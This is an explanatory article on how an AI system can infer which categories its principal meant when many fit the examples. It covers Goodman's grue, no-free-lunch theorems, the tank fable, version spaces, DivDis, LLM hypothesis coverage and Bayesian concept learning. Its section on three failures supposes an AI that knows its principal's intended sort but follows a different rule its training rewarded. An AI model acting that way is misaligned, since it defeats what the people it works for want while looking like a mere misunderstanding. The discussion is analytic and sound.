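# Inferring which categories a person meant when many fit the evidence

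## Why examples do not settle which categories were meant

People who want help with sorting rarely spell out the whole rule. They sort a few items, give a short instruction or just start working, and expect the helper to continue in the same way. When the helper is an AI system, the person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. The system has to work out how its principal would sort new cases, but a handful of examples nearly always fits many different rules. Philosophers recognised this problem long before anyone tried to build a machine that could handle it.

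### Eight blocks

For example, the principal has eight blocks, one for each combination of color (red or blue), shape (round or square) and size (large or small). The principal puts the large red round block in bin A and the small blue square block in bin B, then leaves the AI to sort the other six.

Each of the six remaining blocks can go in either bin, so 2^6 = 64 complete sorts agree with what the principal did. Three of them use a single feature, putting all the red blocks, all the round blocks, or all the large blocks in A. Others need a slightly longer description, such as "A gets any block with at least two of the features large, red and round" or "A gets the large red round block and nothing else", and many need a long sentence to describe.

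The choice matters even among the three simple rules. The large red square block goes in A if the rule is colour or size, and in B if it is shape. A block that would go in different bins under two candidate rules is a *separating item*, and each of the six remaining blocks separates one of the three features from the other two. An AI that sorts by shape when its principal meant colour puts four of the six in the wrong bin, while tossing a coin would misplace three on average.

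Using two bins is itself an assumption. A *partition* divides a set of items into groups so that each item is in exactly one group, and eight items have 4,140 partitions if the number of groups is not fixed. The principal put two blocks in different bins, which excludes only the partitions that group those two together. There are 877 of these, the number of partitions of seven items, because the pair can be counted as one item. That leaves 3,263. Any partition or rule that fits all the evidence so far is a *candidate*. A single category, such as "blocks I want to keep", is a partition into two groups, members and non-members.

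### Why logic alone does not pick one

A rule that favours natural categories over contrived ones needs a definition of "natural", and it is hard to give one without slipping in a preference. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman built the standard counterexample in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two generalisations give incompatible predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

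Grue has a date in its definition and green does not, but only because we treat green and blue as basic words. Goodman made this point by adding a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which puts the date in the definition of *our* word. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so no test of grammar or meaning favours green. Appealing to simplicity alone fails for the same reason. *7.6 Limitations*, part of artint.info's online textbook on AI, points out that which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language.

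The rule "A gets the red blocks among those already sorted, and the blue blocks among the rest" is analogous to grue. It fits both placements and is one of the 64.

Goodman's solution was to prefer the better-entrenched word, which is "green" rather than "grue" because people have based far more past predictions on it. Entrenchment depends on human habits, so it helps an AI only to the extent that the AI shares those habits or knows about them. It also doesn't help choose between "red", "round" and "large", which are all well entrenched. Philosophers are still looking for a better solution. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) proposes a new one and argues that solving the riddle for grue alone would not be enough.

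Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* shows that if every possible class of things counts as a property, any two different things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because on this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. So counting shared properties, without favoring some over others, can't show which of the sorted blocks a new block resembles more.

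The proof works by counting. With n items there are 2^n classes, since each item can be in or out. A class that contains two given items can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes. The same number contain the first item but not the second, and the same number contain the second but not the first. These counts are the same for every pair of items. For the blocks, there are 256 classes, and the large red round block shares 64 of them with the large red square block. It also shares 64 with the small blue square block, although those two have no features in common.

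The 64 sorts that fit the principal's two placements are exactly the classes that contain one of the blocks and leave out the other. By the theorem, 64 would have fit whichever two blocks the principal had separated. Suppose the principal had instead put the large red round block in A and the large red square one in B. Only one single-feature sort, by shape, would then fit, but the total would still be 64. These examples are therefore more helpful only to a learner that already gives single features special status.

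Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If resemblance is measured as the share of properties two things have in common, out of all the properties either has, the theorem implies that it is one third for every pair. Admitting fewer properties does not automatically help, because in the cases he examines, philosophers either keep so many that resemblance stays constant or cut so many that different things have nothing in common. He proposes to keep counting shared properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, offers a general theorem that covers both grue and the duckling, which suggests that one gap underlies both puzzles. Somebody has to supply the weights, and for the blocks, the principal's weights are the ones that matter.

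### Inductive bias

In machine learning, an *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that a learner needs one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example that has the same structure as the blocks. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not tasty. If a learner sees the labels for six kinds, four labellings of the other two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both bowls in one of the four, right about one bowl in two of them, and wrong about both in the last. The same reasoning applies to six unsorted blocks. Any way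 of sorting them is fully correct under one of the 64 possible sorts, wrong on every block under another, and wrong on three blocks on average.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because the averaging in his theorems treats every labelling as equally probable, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. They draw a weaker lesson from the theorems, that any procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions must have a bias built in. They argue that many standard methods are better understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model that makes the bias explicit, and that a method can be judged by how well it does relative to its model. If the AI is given a model containing only the three single-feature sorts, at most two more well-chosen blocks are enough to identify which sort the person meant.

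*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. If so, preferring labellings with short descriptions is enough for learning whenever the true labelling has a short description. This argument is good when facts about the world determine the correct labelling, but weaker when a person's intention does, because colour, shape and size are equally short descriptions and the person had one of them in mind.

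*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) shows this bias in a small experiment on a language model. The prompts paired the list [2, 5] with the answer 2 and [4, 3] with the answer 4, which fits both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number". The model then scored 0% on picking the even number from new lists. When the researchers changed the second example to [3, 4] with the answer 4, which rules out "first number", it scored 94% on the same lists. So the model could pick out even numbers, but the ambiguous examples had activated its internal machinery for the competing task. The researchers counted the 0% as a failure because they were scoring for even numbers. An experimenter who had meant "first number" would presumably have marked the same answers correct.

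### Positive only relative to a concept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the problem to what an AI should value. He criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what they have learned as the values of more capable machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd because, he argued, a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would hardly be fooled by a tiny picture.

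Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that the issue is which concept a learner adopts, not whether it can recognise a smile. Suppose a learner sees three photographs of smiles labelled positive, along with frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative, and later meets a molecular smiley face. One concept that fits all the labels includes the new object and another excludes it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, and no extra bit marks it as a smile: "It's only a positive example relative to some particular concept." There are 2^65,536 possible images of that size, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into positive and negative. The AI adopts a concept according to how it generalises, but the correct concept depends on the preferences of whoever labelled the images.

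Yudkowsky also explained why Hibbard could not see the difficulty. When people imagine a powerful machine producing smiles, the boundary they want around "smile" depends on many of their values, which they apply without noticing. To them, the molecular smiley face just looks obviously wrong. They then expect a simple word to convey the whole boundary to the machine, and Yudkowsky calls a category treated this way a magical category.

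The argument proves that the labels permit the bad concept, but it doesn't establish which concept a particular learner will adopt. A learner that had picked up human habits of categorizing along with the labels might well exclude the molecular smiley face, and only experiments on actual systems can show how often that happens.

The same essay tells the best-known story on the subject. The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classifies all 100 photographs they had held back. The Pentagon tries the network on its own pictures and finds it no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and their photographs of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

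Yudkowsky says that this story "might or might not be fact", and it is almost certainly not. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls it an old fable, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version published in 1992 that already calls it a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers dozens of versions that differ on the decade, the army, the telltale feature and even whether a neural network was involved. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He remembered suggesting, at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger for modern image classifiers, because their designers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures. It argues that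 measured cases are better examples, such as a car detector whose accuracy dropped from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it from one photo collection to another.

The story still illustrates the problem well as a fable. "Tank" and "cloudy day" sort the photographs the same way, just as "red", "round" and "large" all fit the principal's first two blocks. None of the 100 held-back photographs separated the two categories either, so a perfect score on them could not show which one the network had learned. Arbital adds that a person looking through the photographs might have noticed that the intended category could be tanks, weather or brightness, and might have asked which was meant.

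### Three failures with different remedies

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) define *task ambiguity* as when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples given. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the example of "university: 大学", which is a correct translation into both Japanese and Chinese, so a prompt made of such pairs does not determine the target language.

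Tamkin and colleagues distinguish an ambiguous task from an ambiguous *input* to a clear task. A reader asked whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" understands the question but cannot answer it. Similarly, someone sorting the blocks might know that colour is the rule but be unable to see a block's colour in poor light. More sorted blocks would settle an ambiguous task, but they would not help here, where the sorter needs better light.

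An AI might also know what the principal meant and not act on it. In the discussion below the Arbital page, one commenter observes that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications, and concludes that the open question is more about motivation than inference. Another replies that this ability can't be assumed in a system still learning by induction what a "user" is, or what a user "wants". They can both be right, about systems at different stages. An AI could predict without error that its principal would put the red blocks in A and still sort by size, because its training rewarded sorting by size. To an observer, this would look just like a misunderstanding, but no number of further examples would fix it. Fixing it requires changing what the system pursues, usually described as its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes.

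### What makes a partition the intended one

So far the blocks have had a right answer that the AI cannot see, but often the principal has no answer either. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a bitter dispute. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could never teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be killing. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard never influenced how anyone labelled the pictures.

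A usable definition therefore needs two clauses. The *intended partition* is the candidate the principal had in mind or, if they had nothing that definite in mind, the one they would endorse on seeing the alternatives. If the principal was thinking "red ones over here", that thought determines where all eight blocks go. It doesn't determine where to put a ninth block with three red faces and three blue ones. The intended partition is then the one the principal would endorse after seeing the candidates side by side, with the ninth block's place under each.

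Goodman's account of how people justify rules of inference suggests how such a verdict could form. A person checks a rule against their judgements about particular cases. When the two conflict, they amend the rule or drop the judgement, depending on which they hold less firmly, and they continue until neither changes. John Rawls later named this process *reflective equilibrium*.

The second clause has weaknesses. The principal's verdict may depend on the wording or on the order in which they see the alternatives. It may also be a change of mind, though the definition treats it as a discovery about what they meant. Or the principal may be content with either of two partitions, in which case the intended partition is a small set and any member of it will do. Saul Kripke raised a deeper doubt. He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as addition except that the answer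 is 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. He asked what fact, past or present, about a person who has only ever added smaller numbers makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus. Appealing to what the principal would endorse does not refute him, but it gives an AI something definite to predict and to check by asking.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Once several candidates fit, the natural next step is to attach a probability to each. A candidate's *prior* is its probability before some piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

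P(candidate | evidence) = P(evidence | candidate) × P(candidate) / P(evidence)

The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, is how probable the evidence would be if the person had meant that candidate. The denominator sums likelihood times prior over all the candidates, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose that after the two placements an AI considers only the single-feature sorts and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to colour, 0.3 to shape and 0.2 to size. The principal then puts the large red square block in A. The block belongs in A if the sort is by colour or size, so each of those has a likelihood of 1. It doesn't belong there if the sort is by shape, so shape has a likelihood of 0. Multiplying the probabilities by the likelihoods gives 0.5, 0 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7, so the posteriors are about 0.71 for colour, 0 for shape and 0.29 for size. If the principal accidentally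 puts one block in ten in the wrong bin, the likelihoods become 0.9 for colour, 0.1 for shape and 0.9 for size, and the posterior for shape is about 0.05 instead of 0.

In both versions, colour is still two and a half times as probable as size, as it was before the third block. The placement was equally likely under both rules, so colour's lead comes entirely from the prior.

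## Listing the categorizations that fit

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates on the AI's list. If the list contains only colour, shape and size, and the principal meant "at least two of the features large, red and round", no evidence can raise the probability of that categorization above zero. The AI therefore has to build a good list before it weighs the candidates.

Questioning the principal doesn't guarantee that a missing candidate will turn up. Arbital describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks and queries its user to find the edge of the category. It generates patches of medium brightness, the user sees no tank in them and answers "not a tank" each time, and the classifier adopts a stricter brightness threshold. Every question refined the same idea, but the classifier needed to notice that the photographs also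 fitted another one.

### Filtering a fixed set of rules

One way to avoid missing an alternative is to list them all in advance. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a learner that keeps each rule until an example conflicts with it. The remaining rules form the *version space*. He discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learns rules in chemical spectroscopy.

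Suppose the language for the blocks allows only rules that join features with "and", such as "A gets the large red blocks". A rule can require either value of a feature or leave that feature out, so the three features give 3^3 = 27 rules. Putting the large red round block in A eliminates every rule that requires small, blue or square, which leaves eight. Putting the small blue square block in B then eliminates only the rule that puts every block in A. Each of the seven remaining rules requires one or more of large, red and round.

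Instead of the whole list, the system can store only the most general and most specific rules that fit, because every rule in between also fits. After two placements, the most general rules are "large", "red" and "round", and the most specific is "large and red and round". With 20 two-valued features, one example in A leaves 2^20 rules, more than a million, but the system needs to store only two.

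The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, explains how to update the boundaries. When a block goes in A, the AI drops any general rule that would exclude it and loosens the specific rules just enough to include it. When a block goes in B, the AI drops any specific rule that would include it and tightens the general rules just enough to exclude it. If the third block is the large red square and it goes in A, the AI drops "round" and loosens the most specific rule to "large and red". That leaves "large", "red" and "large and red". All three rules put the small blue round block in B, so the AI can place it without asking, but they differ on the other four blocks.

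*SILICA* (2026) uses this kind of filtering to certify whether a question has a settled answer. Each of its puzzles about invented languages has a finite set of possible languages, some dictionary entries, and sentences paired with their meanings. The right response is to answer if all the surviving languages give the same answer, even if there are several, and to abstain otherwise.

This certainty is justified only if the fixed language can express the principal's rule. No rule built from "and" alone can express "at least two of the features large, red and round". Suppose the principal has that rule in mind and puts the small red round block in A as the fourth placement. Only "red" then fits all the placements, so the system treats it as certain and would misplace two of the four remaining blocks. The error shows only if the principal places one of those two. For example, if the principal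 puts the large blue round block in A, no rule fits. An empty version space clearly shows that something is wrong, but the cause may instead be a single mistaken placement by the principal.

Allowing every possible sort removes this problem but leaves the learner unable to predict anything about the unsorted blocks. The method works best on short lists of items whose features somebody has already named. It is little use for photographs, because nobody can write a language of rules about pixels that can express "tank".

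### Training classifiers to disagree

With photographs, a system can train several classifiers and treat each one as a candidate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) gave an early method for this, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would label every training photograph correctly. The two classifiers would label a photograph of a cow in the desert differently.

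DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, or *heads*, each of which acts as a separate classifier. It needs labelled images and also unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will work. Training minimises the sum

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers choose. L_xent is the usual penalty for getting labelled images wrong. L_reg stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image, by keeping its mix of answers close to an expected mix. L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled images reveal about the other's:

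L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) ⊗ p(ŷⱼ) )

Here ŷᵢ is head i's answer. The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. It equals zero if the heads are independent.

Lee and colleagues penalised mutual information because disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether a head has found something new. Suppose one head sorts the blocks by colour. A second head that disagreed with it about all six unsorted blocks would put the blue ones in A and the red ones in B, which is the grue-like rule from earlier. The second head still relies on colour, and you could work out every one of the first head's answers from it, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for an exact copy. If the second head sorted by shape instead, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, the lowest possible for an even split of six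 blocks.

Size also gives 0.08 bits, and so do "at least two of the features large, red and round" and "an odd number of those features". The penalty pushes the second head away from colour but doesn't distinguish between shape and these three alternatives. If the head learns shape, the network's inductive bias is the reason.

In 2022, DivDis beat training separate networks on a test that used photographs of water birds and land birds. The labelled photographs showed water birds only against water and land birds only against land. The researchers scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, and two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Giving those networks the same selection step as DivDis raised their score only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither had learned to recognise the birds, leaving no good candidate to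 select. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of the five methods in the comparison. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, against 81.1% for a rival method, when the researchers tuned both with group labels.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual. Suitable unlabelled images are harder to provide, because they have to include cases where the rival features don't occur together, such as cows in deserts. If every unlabelled cow also stands on grass, there are no images on which the heads' predictions can differ.

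Arbital suggests a different approach, which is to blank out the concept the system has learned and see whether it can learn another from the same examples. A similar method, D-BAT, trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared D-BAT with DivDis on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled pictures, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. D-BAT did best when the unlabelled pictures always reversed this pairing, and DivDis did best when the pairing was random. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy under other conditions. This is a problem in practice, because someone who doesn't yet know the rival features can't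 check how they are paired.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of network and pretraining instead of the best could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. A longer list of classifiers can therefore still be a poor one. They point out that the selection step can't recover the intended classifier if it isn't among those trained.

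Both failures can be detected. If the heads give nearly the same answers on new images, the list contains variants of one idea. If every head does badly on a few images that the principal has labelled, the intended candidate is probably missing. Heat maps showing which part of a picture each head relies on can also help. Lee and colleagues used them on a picture of a digit and a vehicle and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knew which one mattered could therefore choose a head without labelling anything.

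### Asking a language model for the alternatives

A language model can propose candidates that a fixed language of rules would leave out. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use this to help people who can show what a program should do but can't write it, such as a spreadsheet user who wants a column of names in another format. A small special-purpose language lets a system enumerate every program that fits the user's examples, but such a language can't express many programs people want. Chan and Cotterell instead sample Python programs from a language model.

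This tends to fill the list with duplicates, because the same behaviour can have many different pieces of code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so Chan and Cotterell run the programs on a finite random sample of inputs and treat those with identical outputs as one candidate. They also prove a limit on how much this can hide. Suppose a program with prior probability p matches the intended program on all N sampled inputs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, it is wrong on at most this share of all inputs:

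(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

If a program has a prior probability of 0.001, the sample contains 200 inputs and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 5%. A larger sample lowers the limit but splits the programs into more groups, so the user may have to answer more questions.

On CodeARC, a set of problems of this kind, the method was more accurate than a language model agent alone for most models tested, by up to 22 percentage points. In some cases it also needed about ten fewer examples. Accuracy still depended on how well the model's probabilities matched the programs people wanted. The theory assumes the model gives the intended program some probability, but a program that is never sampled is missing in practice even if its probability isn't zero.

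In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models leave out correct answers. They set problems with many correct answers, had a program list them all, and usually asked a model for as many answers as there were. One kind of problem asked for diagrams of causes and effects that matched the results of experiments. On a version with 160 solutions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave only correct diagrams, but they found 71%, 72% and 58% of the solutions because they repeated themselves. In the hardest logic problems, 68% of GPT-4o's formulas fitted the data, but it found only 14% of all the formulas that fit. GPT-5 found the most, at 48%.

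The researchers explain such repetition with a short calculation. If K answers share a fraction α of a model's probability, then N independent samples contain on average at most K + N(1 − α) different correct answers. For example, if a model puts 99% of its probability on the three single-feature sorts of the blocks, 64 samples would contain on average at most 3 + 64 × 0.01 = 3.64 of the 64 sorts. On the hard logic problems, tripling the number of samples made little difference to coverage for two of the three models Chen and colleagues tried, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell by ten percentage points. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help either. They conclude that the model's probabilities have to change, which is also the aim of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for listing several interpretations.

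The models also tended to give simple answers. In one comparison, the best of seven models found 61% of the correct formulas with up to three logical operators, but none of the seven found any with more than three. Asking separately for formulas of each length helped four models find some of the longer ones, and Grok-4 found 17% of them, but DeepSeek-R1's overall coverage fell from 26% to 6%. The researchers used the known solutions to decide how many formulas of each length to request, which an ordinary user couldn't do.

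This preference for simple answers probably does less harm when a model is inferring what a person meant, because people often sort by simple rules. But people also make exceptions, and if a principal puts the red blocks in A "except the tiny ones", a model might well leave that rule off its list.

### Grouping without labels

Sometimes a principal asks for a pile of things to be organised without giving any labels, a task called *clustering*. Every partition then fits the evidence, including all 4,140 partitions of the eight blocks. Classical methods such as *k-means* represent each item as a point and group points that lie close together, so whoever chooses the measure of distance largely determines the grouping. The same pictures of cats and dogs can be grouped by species or by colour, and a single measure of distance can't serve both purposes well.

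Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, built a system that lists different ways to group a collection of images. One model writes a caption for every image, and a language model reads the captions and proposes criteria, such as activity, location and mood. It then merges overlapping criteria, such as "outdoor" and "open space", and discards irrelevant ones, such as "high resolution". The system groups the images under each remaining criterion at three levels of detail. For cuisine, the levels might be European, Mediterranean and Italian.

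To test for missing criteria, the researchers asked people to list ways of grouping each of six collections, and people listed 17 for a collection of everyday scenes. The system found more of these criteria from captions than from short tags, by about 32 percentage points on average, because tags leave out much of the context. A single playing card was often enough to suggest grouping by suit, but coverage fell on everyday scenes when the system had fewer images. A thorough search therefore takes a lot of computation, since the system writes a caption for every image and then another for each criterion. It also can't find criteria that the captions leave out. Its groups matched the reference groups about 62% of the time on average, almost the same as an earlier method that received the criteria and the number of groups in advance.

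If the principal names a criterion, the system has to follow it. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to group images by a given criterion. They made about 280,000 practice tasks from photographs labelled with the object's name, colour, shape, pattern and texture. In each task, the model sorted 10 to 30 images into two to four groups. They tested it on kinds of object it hadn't seen in training, and on photographs of people grouped by action, mood or location. Each test combined images from two classes. The table gives the percentage of images in the right group.

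| Criterion | k-means, which ignores the criterion | Earlier method using captions | GPT-4o without extra training | Trained model with the most image detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 90.0 | 91.9 | 67.6 | 99.5 |
| Colour | 66.4 | 69.7 | 66.4 | 84.3 |
| Pattern | 62.4 | 76.1 | 65.6 | 94.4 |
| Shape | 75.8 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 83.7 |
| Texture | 78.5 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| Action | 79.9 | 93.7 | 80.6 | 94.1 |
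| Mood | 70.9 | 75.7 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| Location | 78.1 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 81.7 |

Scores in the sixties are weaker than they look. The scoring matches the model's groups to the reference groups in whichever way fits best, so randomly splitting 20 images into two groups would score about 59%.

Training on named criteria helped most with pattern. A version of the model with a medium amount of image detail scored 93% on pattern after this training, but only 65% after training to group by object alone. The object-only version did better on location, with 86% against 77%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on mood and location to training photographs dominated by foreground objects, from which the model learned to overlook faces and backgrounds.

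Such mistakes are hard to see because the model returns only a group number for each image, and a grouping by the wrong criterion looks as tidy as one by the right criterion. The method also takes a lot of computation for large collections, since all the images have to fit into the model's input together. Thirty images at full detail would take nearly 22,000 units of input, so the researchers averaged neighbouring parts of each image to save space.

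For free text, a principal can describe the purpose of the grouping in a sentence. In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), this optional description, such as "cluster by issue type", goes to every part of a system of cooperating language model agents. The principal also gives a range for the number of groups. Six or seven agents usually start by reading samples of the texts and drafting categories, with instructions to look at the texts in different ways, for instance by action or by object. Another agent merges the drafts and marks a category as less certain if only one agent proposed it. Other agents test the categories on unread texts, investigate problems, and check whether the result suits the stated purpose.

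On seven benchmarks, the system's average score on a standard measure of agreement between partitions was 47% higher than the strongest earlier method's. Two of the benchmarks group the same 2,974 requests to a digital assistant differently, one into 60 intentions and the other into 18 subject areas. The approach needs a powerful model to develop the categories, with no fixed limit on the number of steps, and a separate call to a cheaper model for every text.

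Finding the categories seems to be harder than using them. In *ClusterFusion*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a language model name the topics in a collection and then assign each text to one. Its accuracy on questions to an online bank was 68%, compared with 89% when the researchers supplied the correct topics. Telling the model what the user wants can narrow this gap. For comments on a product video, for example, a stated preference led it to put remarks about a salad bowl and the presenter's beard into one low-priority group instead of spreading them over several. Adding such preferences and background knowledge raised accuracy on those comments from 54% to 66%.

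The order of the texts also affected accuracy. The same model scored 72% on a set of tweets in random order and 87% on the same set when similar tweets were placed together. A principal can easily check for this effect by shuffling the texts and running the system again. If the categories change, the first list was incomplete or depended partly on the order.

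## Weighing the candidates by plausibility and by how examples were drawn

A list of candidates doesn't show which one the principal meant. When the principal put the large red square block in A, that supported colour and size equally. The AI can use examples to distinguish between the candidates better if it considers how the principal came to show them.

Psychologists often use Bayes' rule to model how people learn a category from examples. To judge a new item, the learner adds up the posteriors of the candidates that contain it:

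P(item belongs | examples) = Σ P(candidate | examples), summed over the candidates that contain the item

The learner averages over the candidates, weighting each by its probability. A learner unsure of the category therefore gives intermediate answers about items on which the candidates disagree.

### Two ways to pick an example

Suppose the principal shows the AI two red round blocks and says both belong to a category. The candidates are "red" (four blocks), "round" (four), "red and round" (two) and "any block" (eight), and the AI initially treats them as equally probable.

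The principal may have drawn each block at random from the category itself, returning the first before drawing again. If the category has K members, each has a 1/K chance on every draw, so the likelihood of n examples is

P(examples | candidate) = 1/Kⁿ

if the candidate contains all of them, and 0 otherwise. This is the *size principle*. Among the categories that contain every example, the smaller ones gain probability, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. For the two blocks, the likelihoods are 1/16 for "red", 1/16 for "round", 1/4 for "red and round" and 1/64 for "any block". They sum to 25/64, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors.

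Alternatively, the principal may have picked blocks at random from all eight and said whether each one belonged. The chance of picking these two blocks is then the same whatever the category is, and the principal would say yes to both under all four candidates. So the likelihoods are equal, and the posteriors are the same as the priors.

| Candidate | Blocks in it | One draw from the category | Two draws from the category | Two random draws with labels |
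|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 22% | 16% | 25% |
| Round | 4 | 22% | 16% | 25% |
| Red and round | 2 | 44% | 64% | 25% |
| Any block | 8 | 11% | 4% | 25% |

The size principle favors smaller categories because the examples would be a suspicious coincidence under larger ones. If the category were "any block", two random members would both be red and round only one time in sixteen. How the examples were drawn also affects predictions about new items. A red square block fits "red" and "any block", so its chance of belonging to the intended category is 20% if the examples were drawn from that category and 50% if they were random blocks that were then labeled.

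An AI can often tell which procedure produced its examples. The size principle is reasonable for a folder that someone has filled with messages worth keeping, since it contains only members, but not when the AI picks messages and the person answers yes or no. When both procedures seem equally likely, the AI can average over them, which gives "red and round" a probability of 59%. This is close to the 64% for draws from the category, because finding two members in two tries is evidence that the principal was drawing from it. If the principal doesn't return the first block before drawing the second, the 64% rises to 73%. A principal who picks examples in order to teach follows neither procedure, so the AI needs a model of communication for that case.

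People also choose examples by mistake. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) allows for this by giving each example a 10% chance of being a random item. Suppose the third example is a blue round block. Without this allowance, the probabilities of "red" and "red and round" drop to zero, and "round" rises to 89%. With it, "round" reaches only 72%, and "red and round" still has 14%.

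All of this still requires a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that if every possible subset has the same prior, the size principle always favours the subset that contains only the examples. For the blocks, 64 subsets contain both red round ones. If these subsets all have the same prior, each of the other six blocks has a 38% chance of belonging, so a red square block is no more likely to belong than a blue square one. Under the four-candidate list, the red square block had a 20% chance and the blue square block 4%. These chances could differ because the list gave the other 60 subsets a prior of zero.

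### The number game

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum tested this account of learning in the late 1990s with a number game, described in his paper *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100, and the player sees a few of these, chosen at random. Eight people rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, even though "even numbers" also fit the examples. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples, with ratings dropping below one half about two or three places beyond them.

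Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 candidates. Some were mathematical properties, such as odd numbers, primes or multiples of ten, and the rest were all the intervals of consecutive numbers. The model split half of the prior probability equally among the mathematical properties and the other half among the intervals, with medium-length intervals getting the most.

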